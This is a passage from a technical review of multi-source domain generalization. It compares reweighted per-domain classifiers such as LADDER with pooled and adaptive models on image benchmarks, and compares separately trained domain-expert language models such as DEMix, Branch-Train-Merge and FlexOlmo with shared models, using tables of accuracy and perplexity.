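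The first part comes from fitting the source classifiers. The satellite experiment below has 62 classes and 512 content features, so p is 61 × 512 = 31,232. The experiment required only 512 images per source. With that few, the first part would be about 8 before constants, which is too large for a useful guarantee.

The second part, S, shrinks slowly if the style features have many dimensions. With q dimensions (more than two) and n₀ unlabelled target images, the target's share of S is proportional to n₀^(−1/q). For q = 4, using 1,024 images instead of one reduces this share to 18% of its initial value. For the 128 dimensions in the experiments, it falls only to 95%. This rate is probably too pessimistic, since the style features may vary mainly in a few directions.

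The third part is the mismatch between the target and its nearest sources. The table gives its value for an illustrative case and for the settings in the two experiments.

| Nearest sources used | d = 2 | d = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 of 64 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 6 of 64 (camera traps) | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| 5 of 11 (satellite images) | 0.67 | 0.91 |

Halving this part with K fixed takes 4 times as many sources if d is 2 and 256 times as many if d is 8.

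In both experiments, five or six neighbours did better than one, although the bound gives no reason to use more than one. A larger K increases the third part of the bound without reducing the first, because the proof uses the error of the worst-fitted source classifier and does not account for the benefit of averaging.

### Against an additive pooled model and a fixed rule

Jiang and colleagues also compare reweighting with two kinds of shared model. They assume that a class's score is (a + c·b)·z, where z is the content and c is the domain's position on a line. They also assume that the content averages zero, has the same distribution in every domain and is unrelated to the style.

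Their additive pooled model gives each class a score of u·z + v·s, where s is the image's style, so style can only shift a score, as with the linear classifiers on PACS. If a content feature has a slope of 1 in half the domains and −1 in the other half, the best additive model gives it a slope of zero, even if the domain can be identified perfectly from the style. In general, the model's excess loss is at least a constant times the variance of c times the squared size of b, however much data it has.

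The other rival, a fixed invariant rule, uses one position c_fix for every target. If the weighted average of the source positions is ĉ and the target's position is c₀, the excess loss of reweighting is at most a constant times

((c₀ − ĉ) / (c₀ − c_fix))²

of the fixed rule's excess loss. For a target at 2, a weighted position of 1.5 and a fixed position of 0, this is 1/16 times the constant. The constant is at least 1, and the result assumes that the learner knows the source rules exactly. A fixed rule that happens to lie close to the target can still win.

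Neither result rules out a more flexible shared model, because a pooled model that can multiply content by style can represent the true rule. Jiang and colleagues tested such models in a simulation with nine sources at positions from −5 to 5, one target within that range at 2 and another outside it at 6. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Target at 2 | Target at 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
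| Additive pooled model | 54.8 | 41.9 |
| Pooled model with products of content and style | 61.7 | 85.0 |
| Network that turns a style summary into a classifier | 64.5 | 84.1 |
| LADDER | 72.6 | 85.7 |
| True rule | 80.9 | 91.9 |

For the target at 6, nearly all of the gain over the additive model comes from letting style change the slopes, which a shared model can also do. For the target at 2, LADDER leads by 8 points. Only two of the 16 summary numbers mattered, and the flexible shared models had to learn which two from only nine domains. This may explain why their accuracy varied so much between runs.

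For the target at position 6, LADDER's coefficients were further from the truth than those of the two flexible shared models in the table, because a weighted average of sources cannot go beyond position 5. This hardly affected accuracy, since a rule that has the right direction but is too weak usually still picks the right class.

### Satellite images and camera traps

The first test on real data is to classify satellite images into 62 types of building and land use. Each of 11 years is a source, and the target is images from later years. D3G's tests divided images from the same collection by geography, so the scores are not comparable. The second test is to identify 182 animal species in camera-trap photographs. The sources are the 64 camera locations with the most photographs, and the test photographs come from other locations.

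The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over five training runs. The per-image gate replaces the distances with the style encoder's estimate of which source each image came from, much like the method of Mancini and colleagues. The per-camera gate averages those estimates over all photographs from one camera.

| Method | Satellite images | Camera traps |
| --- | --- | --- |
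| ERM | 46.68 | 42.26 |
| Separate classifiers, equal averaging | 49.65 | 44.42 |
| Nearest source only | 49.12 | 57.96 |
| Per-image gate | 49.98 | 58.00 |
| Per-camera gate | – | 59.22 |
| LADDER | 50.19 | 61.71 |

On satellite images, the choice of weights hardly matters. LADDER is 3.5 points more accurate than ERM, but equal averaging alone gives 3.0 of those points. LADDER's lead over the per-image gate is 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 0.6. Using only the nearest year's classifier lowers accuracy by about one point, so the classifiers for different years seem nearly interchangeable.

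The 3.0-point gain is also weak evidence for separate classifiers, because the equal average is itself a single linear classifier, the same for every target. The gain could come from how LADDER trains its features, or from fitting the classifiers after freezing those features. A single classifier fitted to all the years on the same frozen features would settle this, but Jiang and colleagues do not report one.

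On camera traps, by contrast, the weights account for 17.3 of the 19.5 points gained over ERM. A clear picture of a leopard has the same label everywhere, but when an animal is blurred or half hidden, the most likely species depends on which ones live nearby. Differences in species frequencies therefore change P(y | x) for ambiguous pictures, so the shift between sites is not purely covariate. This makes a classifier from a similar site more useful than an average over 64 sites.

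LADDER used the camera's ID to group the test photographs and computed separate weights for each camera. When it used one set of weights for all the test photographs, its accuracy fell to 41.2%, below ERM, because a summary that mixes many habitats does not describe any of them. Most of the gain does not require the IDs. The per-image gate gets 58.0% without them, presumably because the background of a single photograph already gives a lot of information about the site. LADDER beats the per-camera gate, which has the same information, by 2.5 points (interval 0.5 to 4.5).

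LADDER also looks better on accuracy because accuracy depends mostly on the common species. Macro F1 gives every species equal weight. It scores each species by combining the share of its photographs that the model labels correctly with the share of the model's predictions of that species that are correct, then averages the scores. The table compares LADDER with ARM-CML, a shared model that also receives a summary of the target's unlabelled inputs. The middle column shows mean accuracy over the 35 test locations with at least 50 photographs.

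| Method | Accuracy | Mean accuracy per location | Macro F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 42.26 | 33.29 | 11.23 |
| Equal averaging | 44.42 | 34.13 | 4.53 |
| Per-image gate | 58.00 | 48.16 | 14.40 |
| LADDER | 61.71 | 50.01 | 11.61 |
| ARM-CML | 54.08 | 49.52 | 14.74 |

LADDER's macro F1 is barely higher than ERM's and three points lower than ARM-CML's. A likely reason is that each source classifier was trained on few examples of species that are rare at its own site, so it seldom predicts them. Jiang and colleagues chose K and τ by macro F1 on validation data, so poor tuning for this measure is not the obvious explanation. LADDER's overall accuracy is 7.6 points higher than ARM-CML's, but the lead shrinks to half a point when each location counts equally, so most of it must come from a few cameras with many photographs.

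### Shared models that adapt to a batch

ARM-CML is one version of the approach that Zhang, Marklund and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Adaptive Risk Minimization*. Each training step draws a batch of inputs from a single source domain, and a shared model adapts to them without using their labels. Training then measures the adapted model's errors against the labels and adjusts both the model and the way it adapts.

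In ARM-CML, a small network turns each input into a vector, and the average vector of the batch becomes an extra input to every prediction. This is similar to marginal transfer learning but uses a neural network instead of kernels. Another version, ARM-BN, adapts by recomputing the means and variances that the network uses to rescale its internal features.

A batch can help when a single input is ambiguous. In handwriting, one person's "a" may look like another person's "2". In an example from Zhang, Marklund and colleagues, an adaptive model misreads such an "a" as a "2" when it has only two characters from the writer, but reads it correctly when it has 50.

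On 35 new writers, ERM averaged 80.1% accuracy and ARM-CML 85.7%. The same network trained on batches that mixed writers reached 81.5%, so most of the gain came from learning from one writer at a time. For the hardest writer, accuracy rose from 62.9% with ERM to 67.8% with ARM-CML and 72.6% with ARM-BN. On small photographs with artificial blur, noise and other corruptions, ARM-BN raised average accuracy from 69.8% to 80.9%. Recomputing the means and variances without special training gave 79.4%.

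When test images arrived one at a time instead of all at once, the adaptive models approached their full accuracy after about 10 rotated digits or 25 corrupted photographs.

On camera traps, ARM-CML does not seem to benefit from this kind of adaptation. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the photographs between locations before averaging the vectors, accuracy stayed at 54.1% and macro F1 rose from 14.7 to 15.1. With a single average for all the test photographs, the mean accuracy per location was 49.98%, almost the same as LADDER's 50.01%. A shared model can therefore match LADDER on that measure without information about which camera took each picture. ARM-CML's advantage over ERM must come from something other than recognising the location, and the experiments do not show what.

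### Hidden domains and learned summaries

LADDER takes the source domains as given, but a hospital or a camera location may contain several kinds of data. *Gated Domain Units for Multi-source Domain Generalization* (Föll, Dubatovka and colleagues, 2022) instead assumes that all domains are mixtures of the same hidden *elementary distributions*. Its network learns a set of points to represent each elementary distribution and a predictor for each. The weights on the predictors depend on how similar a new input, or batch of inputs, is to each set of points.

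This relaxes the assumption of Mansour and colleagues that the target is a mixture of the sources. Suppose one clinic has 70% urban and 30% rural patients, and another has 40% and 60%. A new clinic with 10% urban patients is a mixture of urban and rural patients, but not a mixture of the first two clinics. The method still has to find the two groups without data on which patients belong to each.

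Föll and colleagues tested the method on five collections of digits, holding out one at a time. With ten units on features from an already trained network, accuracy averaged 86.4%, against 81.7% for ERM and 82.4% for an ensemble. The largest gain was on house numbers, from 70.2% to 79.7%. Training the features and units together raised the average less, to 85.2%. On eight more realistic data sets, five units outperformed ERM consistently but did not beat LISA, a shared model trained on blends of examples.

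Another alternative is domain-specific nonparametric regression, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2026. Jiang and colleagues describe it as mapping the target's unlabelled inputs to a prediction function for that domain. In their image experiments, a network summarises the inputs in eight numbers, which a shared model uses in its predictions. The method scored 45.5% on satellite images, below ERM, and 47.4% on camera traps.

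But the camera-trap comparison was uneven, because this method got one summary for all the test photographs and LADDER got one per camera. With one summary each, Zheng and colleagues' method leads by 47.4% to 41.2%. The simulation comparison is even less informative, because the summary was the average input, which is zero in every domain. The method therefore had no information about the target's position and did no better than ERM.

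### Choosing variables instead of domains

In *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, Zuo and Wang (2026) use unlabelled data for a narrower decision. They fit one pooled predictor for each subset of the input variables, then use the target's inputs to choose one predictor or weight several.

Suppose a disease depends on age and smoking, and the clinics record age but not smoking. A breath test that reflects smoking improves the predictions, although it does not cause the disease. If a clinic's device becomes unreliable, the readings vary more and their correlation with age changes. The learner can detect both changes without diagnoses and switch to the predictor that leaves out the test. But it can learn to do this only if the device was also unreliable in some of the source clinics.

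Zuo and Wang compare variable selection with a domain-informed linear model, which can change every coefficient according to a summary of the inputs. In their basic simulation, the domain-informed model has the lower mean squared error, 1.81 against 2.11. With eight irrelevant variables added, its error rises to 3.02, while that of variable selection rises only to 2.15. The domain-informed model does worse here because it has to learn how each extra coefficient depends on the summary. It also does worse when the shifts in the source domains are much weaker than those in the target, because it has to extrapolate.

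Results on real data were similar. For bicycle rentals, with each day as a domain and only four weather variables, the domain-informed model had an error of 30.4, compared with 33.8 for variable selection and 35.1 for pooled least squares. For incomes in the US states and Puerto Rico, both adaptive methods improved on pooling by less than 1% when a network learned the summary. With a simple fixed summary, the domain-informed model's error nearly doubled, mainly because Alaska's summary was far outside the range of the training states. Its error for Alaska was 24.1, compared with 0.9 for variable selection and 0.8 for pooled least squares.

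Variable selection avoids this kind of failure because it can only choose or average predictors fitted to the pooled data. LADDER is similarly protected, though it fits each of its classifiers to a single domain.

### When similar inputs have different rules

All of these methods need some link between a domain's inputs and its rule, as the clinics with the same share of high markers but different disease rates showed. *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) also states this requirement. An example from Zuo and Wang shows how two different changes can look identical.

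Suppose the outcome is the sum of smoking, age and noise, and the breath test equals smoking minus age plus measurement noise. Smoking, age and the two noise terms are independent with variance 1, and the learner fits its predictors before anything changes. The table gives the predictors' mean squared errors after two possible changes, each of which adds a variance of 4.

| What varies more in the target | Variance of the test | Error with the test | Error without it |
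| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Measurement noise | 7 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Smoking | 7 | 2.5 | 6 |

In the last two rows, age and the breath test have exactly the same joint distribution. If the device is noisier, the learner should drop the test, but if smoking varies more, dropping it more than doubles the error. No method that uses only the inputs can choose correctly in both cases, however many patients the data include. The learner needs other evidence, such as a maintenance record for the device or a few diagnoses.

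The opposite problem is that inputs can differ in ways unrelated to the rule. In LADDER's simulation, six of the eight style features were noise of this kind. With one unlabelled example from the target, LADDER was about as accurate as equal averaging. With 1,000 examples, it reached 73.0% and 85.8% on the two targets, compared with 49.6% and 38.7% for equal averaging. More unlabelled data reduced the random error in the distances, but it would not have helped if the noisy features had differed systematically between domains.

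Learned style features may also contain information about class. On satellite images from the source years, a simple classifier predicted land use from the style features with 95.9% accuracy, almost as well as from the content features (96.5%). A small distance between two domains' summaries may therefore mean that the same classes are common in both. This could help on camera traps, where nearby species matter, but it is not evidence that the same image would have the same label in both domains.

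Jiang and colleagues checked whether source years with similar styles also had similar classification rules. For each of the 55 pairs of years, they compared the style distance with the loss when each year's classifier predicts the other year's labels. The rank correlation was 0.53, so classifiers tended to transfer better between years with similar styles, but with many exceptions.

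## Language models: separately trained domain experts

LADDER had to choose its weights without any labels from the target. But text supplies its own labels, because a language model predicts each word from the words before it, and the word that follows shows whether the prediction was right. A learner with several models can therefore check, word by word, which of them best predicts a new legal contract.

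Language models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words. The usual measure of error is *perplexity*, the exponential of the average log loss per token, and lower is better. A model that always split its probability evenly among 20 tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 20.

### One expert per domain

In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained language models on eight domains: news sentences, computer science papers, US court opinions, medical papers, web pages, news articles, Reddit comments and Amazon reviews. The models were transformers, in which attention layers that pass information between words alternate with feedforward layers that process each word separately. A DEMix model has eight versions of every feedforward layer, one per domain, and shares everything else. Training on a court opinion updates the shared parts and the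 legal version of each feedforward layer. Each word passes through only one version, so a training step takes as much computation as in an ordinary model. But the largest DEMix model has 7 billion parameters, compared with 1.3 billion for its ordinary counterpart.

In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) trained a *seed model* on text from all eight domains, usually with half of the total compute. They then made eight copies, the experts, and continued training each on a single domain. After the split, the experts share no parameters, so different groups can train them on different machines and at different times.

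### Weights from past predictions

Both methods weight each expert by the probability that the text comes from its domain. If P_j is the distribution that expert j predicts, the combined prediction is

P(next word | text) = Σ_j P(domain j | text) · P_j(next word | text)

and Bayes' rule gives the weights:

P(domain j | text) = π_j P_j(text) / Σ_i π_i P_i(text)

Here π_j is the prior probability of domain j, and P_j(text) is the product of the probabilities that expert j assigned to each word so far. The weights have the same form as those in the distribution-weighted rule of Mansour and colleagues, and the densities come from the experts themselves.

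For example, suppose a medical expert and a news expert have equal priors, and the text begins "The patients received a single". If the medical expert gives these words four times the probability that the news expert does, their weights are 80% and 20%. Suppose the medical expert gives "dose" a probability of 30% and the news expert gives it 5%. The combined probability is 0.8 · 30% + 0.2 · 5% = 25%. If the next word is "dose", the medical expert's weight rises to 24/25 = 96%. If the medical expert's prior were 10% instead, its weight would be 31% before "dose" and 73% after it.

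Small advantages build up quickly. If one expert gives every word 1% more probability than the other, the odds in its favour are about 21,000 to 1 after 1,000 words.

In the clinic example, this is like weighting the twenty clinics' models by how well each diagnosed the new clinic's earlier patients. The weights can therefore reflect a difference in the labelling rule, which may not show up in unlabelled inputs.

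Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues tried three priors. The first is equal for all domains, and the second is updated from earlier text in the target domain. The third, the "cached" prior, is estimated from a separate sample of about 100,000 tokens from the target domain and then stays fixed. Li and colleagues also used a cached prior, so their results depend on some labelled data from the target domain, although no expert trains on it.

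### Results on unseen domains

The eight unseen domains in *DEMix Layers* were breaking news, contracts, COVID-19 research, papers on language processing, computer code, old books, tweets and restaurant reviews. All the models in the table were trained for about 48 hours on the same number of processors. The figures are average perplexities across these domains for the smallest and largest models, measured by parameters per processor.

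| Method | 125 million | 1.3 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared model | 25.3 | 17.1 |
| Shared model with the best of the eight domain labels | 24.8 | 18.0 |
| Best single expert | 28.8 | 21.1 |
| Equal averaging | 27.2 | 20.1 |
| Bayes weights, equal prior | 24.5 | 18.7 |
| Bayes weights, updated prior | 21.9 | 17.1 |
| Bayes weights, cached prior | 21.4 | 17.0 |

Averaging the experts equally predicts worse than the shared model at both sizes. With the cached prior, the experts beat the shared model by 15% at the smaller size but by less than 1% at the larger one. The gain was largest on tweets, so the average overstates the gain on a typical domain.

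The reported perplexities with the equal and cached priors differ by 10 to 14%, which is surprisingly large. An equal prior gives each of the eight experts a starting weight of 1/8, and no prior can give an expert more than 1. If the experts' predictions are combined exactly as in the formula, an equal prior can therefore add at most log 8, or about 2.1, to the total log loss of a text compared with any other prior. Over a sequence of 1,024 tokens, that raises perplexity by about 0.2%. The implementation must have departed from the formula. One illustration in the paper shows the weights combining the experts inside each layer instead of combining their final predictions, which may partly explain the discrepancy.

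Li and colleagues used the same sixteen domains and again matched the training compute. They added a control in which each of the eight experts trained on a random part of the pooled data. The table gives perplexities on the unseen domains.

| Method | 125 million | 350 million | 750 million | 1.3 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared model | 25.2 | 20.8 | 19.3 | 18.4 |
| DEMix | 23.4 | 19.9 | 17.7 | 17.6 |
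| Separate domain experts | 22.4 | 18.6 | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| Experts on random parts | 26.0 | 23.1 | 20.9 | 20.4 |

The domain experts beat the shared model by 11% at both the smallest and the largest size, so here the gain does not vanish with size. But the largest shared model is weaker than the one in *DEMix Layers*, which reached 17.1 on the same domains. The experts would beat that model by about 5%.

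The random control shows that having eight times as many parameters does not by itself explain the gain. After the split, each expert trains on only an eighth of the text, and without specialisation this makes the combined experts worse than the shared model. Li and colleagues suggest that the random experts also make similar errors, which averaging cannot remove.

Performance on the training domains was best when 20 to 50% of the updates were spent on the shared seed model, while performance on unseen domains was best at 50 to 80%. Features learned from all the domains together evidently matter more when the domain is new. Without seed training, the largest experts had a perplexity of 17.8 on unseen domains, which is still better than the shared model but much worse than the 16.3 they reached with seed training.

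In a larger experiment, Li and colleagues trained 64 experts of 350 million parameters each and tested them on 16 other domains. The experts matched a shared model of 1.3 billion parameters while using about 40% of its training compute. But many of the unseen domains closely resembled a training domain, so the experiment tests new combinations of familiar kinds of text more than unfamiliar kinds. When the experts were combined for film reviews from IMDb, the expert on film and television reviews got 66% of the weight, and for tweets about COVID-19, the Twitter expert got 48%.

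Training on text from the target domain helps far more than choosing good weights for the existing experts. When Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues added an expert for each of the eight new domains, with at most an hour of training per expert, the largest model's perplexity on those domains fell from 17.0 to 12.5.

### Combining outputs or averaging parameters

Running every expert on every text takes a lot of computation. Averaging the experts' parameters reduces this by producing a single network of the original size. On unseen domains, an equal average did worse than the shared model, with a perplexity of 19.5 against 18.4 at the largest size. Li and colleagues report that an average weighted by the domain probabilities beat the shared model at every size from 350 million parameters up, but did worse than combining the experts' outputs. On the training domains, the largest models had perplexities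 of 14.2 for the shared model, 13.4 for the weighted parameter average and 13.0 for the combined outputs.

Parameter averaging works only if the experts stay close to one another. Without a seed phase, averaging produced perplexities in the thousands, even though all the experts started from the same random parameters. A network's output is not linear in its parameters, so the average of two good networks can be useless if they have developed different internal features.

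Later results fit this pattern. *Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval* (2026) reports that merged specialists beat training on mixed domains in four model families, though with only one training run per configuration. Those specialists came from light fine-tuning that changes the model little. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) averaged experts that had been trained much more. Their merged model scored 6.5 on a set of benchmarks where the original model scored 31.3. Leaving out the longest phase of the experts' training raised the merged score to 36.9.

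In *Signature-Guided Capacity Occupancy for Dense Expert Merging*, Tung, Kim and colleagues (2026) limit how much each expert may change each layer, based on how much the experts conflict there. This improved the merged model in all 21 of their settings, by 15% on average. But they compared it with other ways of merging, so the results don't show whether one model trained on all the data would do better.

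### How much the domain can add

The kind of shift depends on how much text the model has already read. After the two words "The court", the most likely next word may differ between a sports report and a legal judgment, which is concept shift. After a page of either text, the domain is obvious from the words. Being told the domain would then hardly change the prediction, so the shift is close to covariate shift.

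Knowing the domain reduces an ideal predictor's expected log loss at each position by the expected amount of new information that the next token gives about the domain. Summed over the text, these reductions cannot exceed the initial uncertainty about the domain, which is at most log 8 for eight domains. Over 1,024 tokens, knowing the domain can therefore lower the ideal perplexity by at most 0.2% on average.

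On its training domains, DEMix with cached weights beat the shared model by 11% at the smallest size and 1.5% at the largest. Nearly all of that gain must come from the shared models being too small or having too little training to use the information in the text. As with the image encoders, a better shared model makes fewer errors that domain information can correct.

The limit is looser for short texts. It is about 10% for a 20-token query, so a domain label could help there. An average over all words can also hide a large error on an important one. Suppose two hospitals write identical notes, except that they prescribe different drugs for the same condition. A shared model cannot tell from a single note which drug comes next, although this affects only one word. If it can also read earlier notes from the same hospital, it can learn which drug that hospital prefers.

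The limit applies to texts from the eight known domains. Both approaches have to extrapolate to a new domain. The experts can produce only a mixture of their eight predictions, while a shared model can combine what it learned from different domains in more complicated ways, such as using the vocabulary of medical papers with the grammar of tweets. But it may combine them badly, and the perplexities above show that small shared models often did.

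### Clusters instead of known sources

Many collections of web text have no record of where each document came from. *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery* (Gururangan, Li and colleagues, 2023) therefore automatically groups documents with similar vocabulary into clusters of equal size and trains one expert per cluster. As in LADDER, each expert's weight falls exponentially with distance, here the squared distance between the preceding text and the centre of the expert's cluster. This rule needs no sample from the target, and it relies on the topic of the text rather than on how well each expert has predicted it so far.

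The experiments used up to 168 billion training tokens, with the same training compute for every number of clusters. At the largest budget, any number of clusters from 2 to 128 gave a lower perplexity than a single model, and 16 was best. With too many clusters, each expert had too little data. Random clusters again did worse than the shared model. The test documents came from the same collections as the training documents, so these results do not measure performance in unseen domains.

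The models were also tested on six text classification tasks, which were further from the training data. With eight worked examples in each prompt, the shared model of 1.3 billion parameters averaged 66.2% accuracy and all 16 experts together averaged 69.9%. The nearest expert alone, which takes the same compute at test time as the shared model, averaged 65.4%. The paper describes the single nearest expert as usually better than the shared model, but in its table the nearest expert scores lower on four of the six tasks. Choosing experts by their performance on the worked examples gave better results than choosing by topic, which again suggests that a few labels are more useful for choosing experts than similarity between inputs.

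How long should a developer train one model before splitting it? Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, worked out when the split begins to pay. Let L be the total loss over K domains, D the number of tokens of shared training, and D′ the number of further tokens for each specialist. One more token for every specialist costs K tokens in total, so splitting starts to pay at the point where

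K · ∂L/∂D = ∂L/∂D′

with both derivatives taken at D′ = 0. With the 16 clusters in their experiments, a token from a domain's own text must be at least 16 times as useful to that domain as a token from the general mixture. This is a high bar early in training, when any text teaches grammar and common facts. Below a certain budget splitting is useless, and that budget rises with the size of the model.

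Seto and colleagues showed the role of capacity by training small networks to memorise two lists of 80,000 invented names and phone numbers. When the lists were identical, continuing to train one network on both was always better. When the lists had half or none of their entries in common and the budget was limited, recall was best with 20 to 40% of the training shared, because one network could not hold both lists accurately. For language models with large budgets, they estimate that a single model could need up to 50 times as much data to match the specialists. But 16 specialists have 16 times as many parameters in total, and a shared model of fixed size eventually stops improving however much data it gets. The estimate also covers only the clusters the specialists trained on, so it is weak evidence about a new domain.

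### Joining the experts in one network

Newer methods combine the experts into a single network. *Branch-Train-MiX* (Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues, 2024) starts with Llama-2, a model with 7 billion parameters, and trains separate copies on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. The final network keeps the experts' feedforward layers separate, adds those of the original model and averages all the other parameters. For each token, a small router selects two of the four versions of each feedforward layer. The router learns this selection during further training on all the data.

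*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for joint training, so organisations can contribute experts without sharing their data. Each expert trains alongside a frozen copy of a public model, which keeps the experts compatible with one another. Without the frozen copy, the average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8. Morrison and colleagues extended the approach to the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and solve problems by trial and error. Their method, BAR, combines experts on mathematics, code, tool use and safety.

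The table compares these methods with shared models. Each score is an average over benchmarks, which differ between papers, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Separate experts | Score | Shared model | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Branch-Train-Merge, best two experts | 43.4 | Ordinary network | 44.5 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 47.9 | Ordinary network, same data | 44.5 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 47.9 | Jointly trained mixture of experts, similar compute | 47.3 |
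| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | Jointly trained mixture, same compute, half the data | 46.3 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | Jointly trained mixture, same data, twice the compute | 51.5 |
| BAR | 49.1 | Ordinary network, retrained on everything | 50.5 |

The shared model does better in three of the six rows. In the first, the separate experts were much better at code (36.6 against 25.8) but much worse at general knowledge questions (26.9 against 39.6). The shared model also had a final phase of training on all the data, which the experts did not have.

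Branch-Train-MiX clearly outperforms an ordinary network, but its lead over a mixture of experts trained jointly from the start is much smaller. Both mixtures have more parameters than the ordinary network, so extra capacity seems to matter more than separate training. Separate training does improve efficiency, since Branch-Train-MiX processed more than twice as many tokens as the joint mixture with slightly less compute.

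FlexOlmo beats joint training by 1.5 points at equal compute but loses by 3.7 points when the joint model can process all the data. Shi and colleagues describe the 3.7-point difference as slight, though it is more than twice as large as FlexOlmo's lead at equal compute.

Morrison and colleagues emphasise that BAR beats a retrained model that scored 47.8. That model missed an intermediate phase of training on large amounts of mathematics and code, which BAR's mathematics and code experts received. The model in the table also had this phase, and it beat BAR even though it is an ordinary network and BAR combines five sets of feedforward layers. BAR's practical advantage is that developers can replace the code expert without retraining the others.

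Most of these benchmarks test skills that one of the experts was trained for. The best evidence on other tasks comes from categories that had no expert. In BAR's tests, the retrained model scored higher than the combined experts on reasoning (31.8 against 30.8) and chat (43.2 against 38.7), but lower on knowledge (27.0 against 28.4). On nine multiple-choice tests in the FlexOlmo experiments, every new expert did worse than the public model, which scored 68.4, but the combination scored 71.0. The joint mixture scored 68.0 with half the data and 73.3 with all of it. Combining experts can therefore help with tasks that none of them handles well alone, but so can training a shared model enough.

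Developers can also *distil* specialists into one model by training it on their answers, as DeepSeek reported doing for its V3.2 model. This shared model needs no router or weights to combine specialists at test time. To find out whether the specialists improve its predictions in new domains, a developer would have to compare it, on tasks outside all the specialists' fields, with a model trained directly on the pooled data using the same total compute.
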